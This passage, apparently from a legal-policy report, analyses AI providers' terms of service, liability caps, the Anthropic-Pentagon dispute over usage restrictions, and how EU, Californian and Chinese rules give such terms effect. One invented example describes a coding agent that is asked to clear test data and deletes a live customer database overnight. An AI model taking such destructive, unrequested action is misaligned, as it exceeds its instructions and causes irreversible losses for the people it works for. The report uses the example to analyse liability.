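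The provider never pays more than 12% of the loss. The outcomes in the last two rows are more likely, because providers make no promises about accuracy. Even if the provider were liable, it could argue that the money the payroll company paid to its customers was an indirect loss, which both Anthropic and OpenAI exclude.

The payroll company's share of the loss depends mostly on who its customers are. If they are businesses, its own liability cap will probably hold and they will bear most of the loss. If they are consumers in Europe, the cap may fail and leave the company with nearly all of the loss, much as Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake. Companies that sell to consumers therefore have the weakest position in the chain, because they owe strict duties to their customers while their supplier's liability to them is capped at a low amount.

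There is a case for leaving the loss with the deployer. It chose to let a chatbot answer questions about tax deadlines when it could have shown customers an official calendar, and the provider doesn't know what each deployer's customers will ask. But the deployer cannot test the model as thoroughly as the provider can, and it cannot repair the model.

An injured customer might sue the provider instead of the deployer, and the provider's cap does not bind someone who never accepted it. OpenAI could then seek reimbursement from the deployer, because its business customers must cover third-party claims related to their applications. If OpenAI had to pay $1 million to someone injured by the payroll company's app, it could demand the full amount from the company, while the company could recover only $60,000 from OpenAI if their positions were reversed. Both have the same cap, but it excludes indemnities,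 which are the deployer's largest risk. California's reluctance to make one company pay for another's active negligence would give the payroll company an argument against paying, and even if that argument failed, OpenAI could collect only what the company had.

### When an agent acts without a check

These contracts assume that someone reads the output before using it, but an AI agent may carry out dozens of steps before anyone looks. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, examined 14 documents governing nine AI coding tools, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Replit. Two researchers independently read them for clauses on ownership, responsibility, data and delegated use, then discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed.

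The providers generally gave users the rights to the code and made them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. They differed more on indemnities. Replit asked users to cover any loss it suffered from their use of its platform, while Cursor listed narrower triggers, such as unauthorized use and violations of law. Treude's main criticism is that the documents treat whatever an agent does as the user's own use of the tool, however little the user was involved.

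The study is small and describes its findings as preliminary. It mixes consumer and business documents, so it cannot show how far companies negotiate better terms. But the criticism is sound, as an invented example shows. A firm asks a coding agent to clear out some test data, and overnight the agent deletes the live customer database, at a cost of $200,000. If an outside contractor had done this, the firm could have sued for careless work, subject to any limits they had agreed, but an agent's terms treat the deletion as the firm's own act.

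Some providers state in their terms that they are not the customer's agent, to prevent comparison with a contractor working on the customer's behalf. In law, an agent acts for another person and owes that person loyalty and care. Loyal Agents found that the business terms of OpenAI and xAI expressly deny this relationship, while the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok do not mention it. The denial protects the provider from its customer, but it does not release the customer from an order that the software placed with a supplier, because the supplier was not a party to the agreement.

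Barry's *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* quotes Mark Khater, who heads a strategy center at the University of Cambridge, as arguing that disclaimers suited software whose operator controlled the result, and that this reasoning fails for agents. Providers can fairly answer that an agent can delete a live database only if somebody gave it access. A better rule would make the customer responsible for the access it grants and the provider responsible when the agent plainly exceeds its instructions. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published terms divide responsibility this way. A deployer could do so for its own customers, for example by promising that its agent will ask before spending money. But it would bear the losses from broken promises, because its provider makes no matching commitment.

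### Does bargaining power explain the difference?

Bargaining power only partly explains why businesses get better terms. Any paying customer gets the copyright promise, including the illustrator who has spent $15 and could not negotiate anything. The informed-minority argument explains this better. Companies with lawyers who read contracts probably account for a large share of providers' business revenue, so providers have a reason to offer a promise that those lawyers want, and small customers benefit too. This mechanism fails for consumers because hardly any of them read the terms.

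Even strong buyers seem to have won little protection against wrong answers. Khater suggests that companies negotiate for a warranty of accuracy in a specific use, partial cover for losses from serious errors, and disclosure of known problems. Barry writes that large banks have the power to demand all three but that most are not using it. Some customers may get more than the published forms show, however. OpenAI lets a signed order override its standard agreement, and those orders are usually private.

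In the federal agreement, agencies got their biggest concessions from OpenAI where the law required them. OpenAI explains in an addendum that some of its usual terms conflict with procurement law, and it deletes the customer's indemnity and the arbitration clause. Federal agencies generally cannot promise open-ended payments that Congress has not funded. OpenAI kept its twelve-month liability cap, even though the government is an enormous customer. Agencies must still warrant that their apps will cause no claims against OpenAI, but the cap would limit what they owe if that proved false.

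### The Pentagon and two forbidden uses

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, contested usage restrictions instead of a liability clause. It wanted to offer Claude for all lawful uses on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. Anthropic agreed to drop all its usage restrictions except those barring mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons.

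Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, he threatened at a meeting that month either to use the Defense Production Act, on the ground that the country's security depended on Anthropic, or to label the company a "supply chain risk." The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as indispensable and the second treats it as dangerous.

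Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth applied the risk label on March 3, and three days later the Department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. He relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

In the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, noted that nobody disputed that the Department could buy from someone else. She asked instead whether the government had broken the law by going further. In August 2026 she struck down one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked a government-wide ban on the company and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

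The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted the Department's concern that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could make military operations fail. In April, the judges had refused to suspend the designation, weighing it against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic estimates the lost business at billions of dollars.

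Katsas worries about the provider's control over access, which is also what lets it enforce a usage policy. OpenAI's agreement for federal agencies limits that control. Agencies must still follow OpenAI's policies, but the main text removes OpenAI's right to suspend the service merely because a customer broke one. OpenAI can still act when the law requires it or in a "security emergency," defined broadly enough to include a credible risk of harm.

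The dispute is poor evidence that large customers can rewrite a provider's rules, because the Department never got Anthropic to drop its two restrictions. The Department could punish the refusal under national security law, which no private customer can do. A bank that disliked the same restrictions could only have switched providers.

A clause may also harm companies that had no part in negotiating it. Lawyers at Blank Rome advise government contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (Law360, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.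 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has overturned three major rulings in the government's favor since 2018. No decision on the request was publicly known by early December 2026.

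## When does regulation give a company's terms legal effect?

To enforce its terms in court, a company usually has to show that the other party agreed to them. Regulators often don't need that proof. Lawmakers can make a company's duties depend on which uses its terms rule out, or require it to have a contract with its users. The terms then have consequences even if no court would enforce them against any user. The EU, California and China have each done a version of this.

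### A provider's own words under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. These include AI for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, and AI safety components in regulated products. Providers must manage the systems' risks, document how the systems work and assess them before sale. The fine for failing to do so can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

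Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, promotional or sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The idea comes from product safety law. It suits a product with one function but fits a chatbot badly, because people use the same chatbot to plan holidays and to rank job applicants.

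Providers therefore have a reason to exclude high-risk uses in their terms, and some had started to, according to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*. Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, thought a provider whose terms didn't mention such uses could also defend itself, because failing to prevent a use is different from designing a system for it.

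The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, are stricter on both points. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing "effectively provides for or promotes such uses." The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers advertise theirs for recruitment and legal research.

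Suppose a provider's usage policy bans ranking job applicants, but its website features a recruiter who uses the product to do so. Under the draft, the system would be high-risk despite the ban. If the provider removed the recruiter's story and repeated the ban in its instructions and sales materials, it would probably avoid the high-risk duties.

Safeguards matter as well as the wording of the terms. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* reports that the draft excludes general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards, such as a chatbot that clearly refuses such requests, from the category of systems meant to influence elections. Safeguards are a better test than consistent paperwork because a refusal also affects users who never open the policy.

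The draft creates an awkward incentive for providers to ban high-risk uses rather than acknowledge them. A provider that allows its model to be used in hiring, on condition that a person reviews every decision, may take on the high-risk duties, while a competitor that prohibits that use in all its materials may owe none of them, even if some customers ignore the ban.

These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), by the compliance software company Secure Privacy, reports that the consultation ran until July 23 and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

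### When a customer changes the purpose

Under Article 25, a business that gives a high-risk purpose to an AI system that was not high-risk legally becomes its provider. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that specific system. CEE Legal Matters gives the example of a company whose employee uses Microsoft's Copilot to screen CVs although Microsoft's policy forbids it. The company might have become the provider of a high-risk system without its managers knowing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called these provisions a "massive time bomb." It is unsettled whether one employee's breach is enough to make the company a provider, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

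Microsoft would not have to sue this customer or prove that the employee had accepted anything, because the duties transfer by statute. This applies only to duties to regulators, though. A person the software injures can still rely on the Product Liability Directive, which no contract can exclude.

The original provider normally has to help the new one. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page lists technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the provider owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A single sentence in a usage policy can therefore leave the customer with a provider's duties but not the information it needs to meet them.

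The exemption is reasonable when a customer knowingly ignored the ban. It is less reasonable for the job applicants, because the company now responsible for the system cannot examine the model that rejected them. The exemption should not apply if the provider's marketing contradicted the ban, because the system would then have been high-risk from the start and the customer would not have changed its purpose.

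Article 25 also makes some contracts compulsory. Anyone who supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with that system's provider on the information and technical access it will give. On the wording of the article, a supplier's ban on high-risk uses does not remove this duty, because the exemption covers only the help owed after a change of purpose. A supplier can still refuse to sign, which would leave the provider unable to comply. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, observes that supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act. For example, a payroll company might rent a model from a cloud seller that obtained it from a third firm, which had modified an open-weight model.

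The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added breaches of these duties to help and to agree in writing to the list that can lead to fines. It also postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25:

| EU rule | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
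| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | None | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk rules for safety components of products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The delay happened partly because Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard. Most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly, which may not take long for a chatbot.

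### Excluding the whole EU

The developer of a general-purpose model has duties of its own, such as publishing a summary of its training data. Under July 2025 guidelines from the European Commission (2025), if a developer first releases a model outside the EU and another firm then builds it into a product sold in Europe, the developer still counts as the model's provider. The exception is when the developer has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way," including the model's use in products meant for sale there. In that case, the firm that built the product becomes the model's provider.

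Meta's terms for Llama 4 probably fall short of the Commission's standard. They grant no rights to people who live in the EU or companies based there, but they let Europeans use products that contain the model. Tencent's license for some Hunyuan models comes closer, because it leaves the EU out of the permitted territory and forbids use there.

If a license's exclusion of Europe takes legal effect, a small firm that ignores the license and sells a product there would have to summarize training data it has never seen. The rule makes more sense as a deterrent than as a way to get the summary written. Assent matters little here, since the exclusion would shift the duty even to a firm that downloaded an unofficial copy of the model and never accepted the license.

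For sexual images, the EU gives terms much less weight. Since December 2, 2026, providers may not sell a system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless they have reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals list "usage restrictions" among the possible measures, alongside refusal training and filters. But measures are adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. xAI had a written ban on pornographic depictions of real people when Grok was undressing them in images on request, so a ban like that would not be enough.

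### California's duty to revoke licenses

California's AI Transparency Act requires companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the content those tools produce. The disclosure records the company's name, the system, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The Act does not apply to text. A 2025 amendment moved its start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026.

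The disclosure would be of little use if licensees could remove it, so the legislature relied on contracts. A company that licenses its system to a third party "shall require by contract" that the licensee maintain the system's ability to include the disclosure. If the company learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that took two weeks to act would be ten days late and could owe $50,000.

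Henderson and Lemley cite the Act as a case of lawmakers relying on license terms that may not be enforceable. The objection is weaker here than for an ordinary usage policy, because the Act itself requires a licensee to stop using the system after the license is revoked, and the state's attorney general or a city or county lawyer can ask a court to order it. Neither the requirement nor its enforcement depends on whether anyone owns a copyright in the model's weights.

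The revocation requirement still has gaps. The 96 hours start only when the company knows about the change, and the Act does not require it to monitor licensees, so a company can avoid the duty to revoke by never checking. Open-weight models are harder to control because revoking a license does not delete a file, and a person who got the model from an unofficial copy is arguably not a licensee at all. Some popular open-source licenses are also irrevocable by their terms, so a developer who used one would have to choose between honoring its license and complying with the Act. The 2025 amendment addresses part of this by prohibiting sites that host models from knowingly offering generators that lack the required disclosures, starting January 1, 2027.

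### China's compulsory service agreement

China requires generative AI providers to sign a service agreement with registered users that sets out the rights and obligations of both sides. The requirement is in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023, which apply to services for the public in mainland China and not to a company's internal tools.

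In China, a provider cannot use its user agreement to escape its responsibility to the state. The article that requires the agreement also makes the provider responsible as the producer of online content, including for political content that the authorities forbid. Pandit and colleagues found a clause in DeepSeek's terms for Europeans that makes the user solely responsible for outputs, but such a clause would not protect a provider from a Chinese regulator. The agreement can only settle matters between the provider and the user, and even there China's Civil Code voids terms that exclude liability for injuring the other party.

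The agreement mostly gives the provider a basis for policing users. A provider that finds someone using its service illegally must warn them, restrict their access or close the account, "in accordance with law and the agreement," and then keep records and report the matter. When the provider finds illegal content, it must stop generating it, remove it and correct the model. Services that could influence public opinion must also register with the authorities before launch. The provider submits its service agreement as part of the filing, whereas American regulators do not normally see a chatbot's terms before the public does.

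Chinese courts have treated service agreements as evidence of care. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a company liable for a service that generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court found the company careless partly because it had not warned users, for example in a service agreement, against infringing other people's rights. The company also had no complaints channel and did not label its images. The court awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400.

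The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled for a provider in a case that became public in January 2026. A chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university and promised 100,000 yuan if it turned out to be mistaken. The court held that this promise did not bind the company. In deciding whether the company had been careless, the court counted in its favor that it had warned users, in the user agreement and on the screen, that the chatbot could make errors. The reasoning resembles *Walters*, in which OpenAI's warnings helped it defend against a claim by a man who had never accepted its terms.

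### Cheap enforcement or self-written duties?

Regulators have good reasons to work through private contracts. California's attorney general would struggle to find every business that has licensed an image generator, but the generator's owner has a list of them, bills them and can often cut them off in minutes. A state that supervises a dozen large providers can indirectly reach thousands of their customers. The contract can be useful without being tested in court, because a business with a compliance department will usually keep a disclosure feature switched on if its license requires it.

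Providers could also compete on their terms. Savova told the news service MLex, whose article CEE Legal Matters published, that the most advanced corporate buyers already look at usage policies when they negotiate. Victoria Hordern of the law firm Taylor Wessing told MLex that she could see providers advertising which uses they permit. A bank that wants AI for credit decisions might pay more to a provider that accepts the high-risk duties.

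The objection is that companies end up defining their own duties. If a provider's obligations depend on how it describes its product, it will choose the description that minimizes them. Pandit and colleagues point out that consumer law has the same weakness, because it relies partly on the terms to establish what quality a consumer can expect, yet none of the six providers they studied clearly describes its service. Providers' power to change their terms unilaterally makes this worse. A provider could add a ban on hiring uses the week before the high-risk rules start, without adding any safeguards or changing what its customers do.

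Which view is right depends on what happens when the contract fails. In China, the provider remains responsible for content whatever its users agreed to. In California, a government lawyer can sue a licensee that ignores a revocation. The objection is strongest against the EU's exemption from helping a new provider, which has no such safeguard because the original provider benefits from having written the ban whether or not it enforces it.

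The EU's own Digital Services Act offers a better model. It requires online platforms to apply the restrictions in their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately. If the AI Act attached a similar condition to a ban on high-risk uses, a provider would have to show that it looked for violations and acted on them before the ban could relieve it of any obligations. Providers would have to monitor customers more closely, including some who handle confidential data. They could limit the intrusion by checking for obvious signs of prohibited use, such as an account that uploads thousands of CVs.
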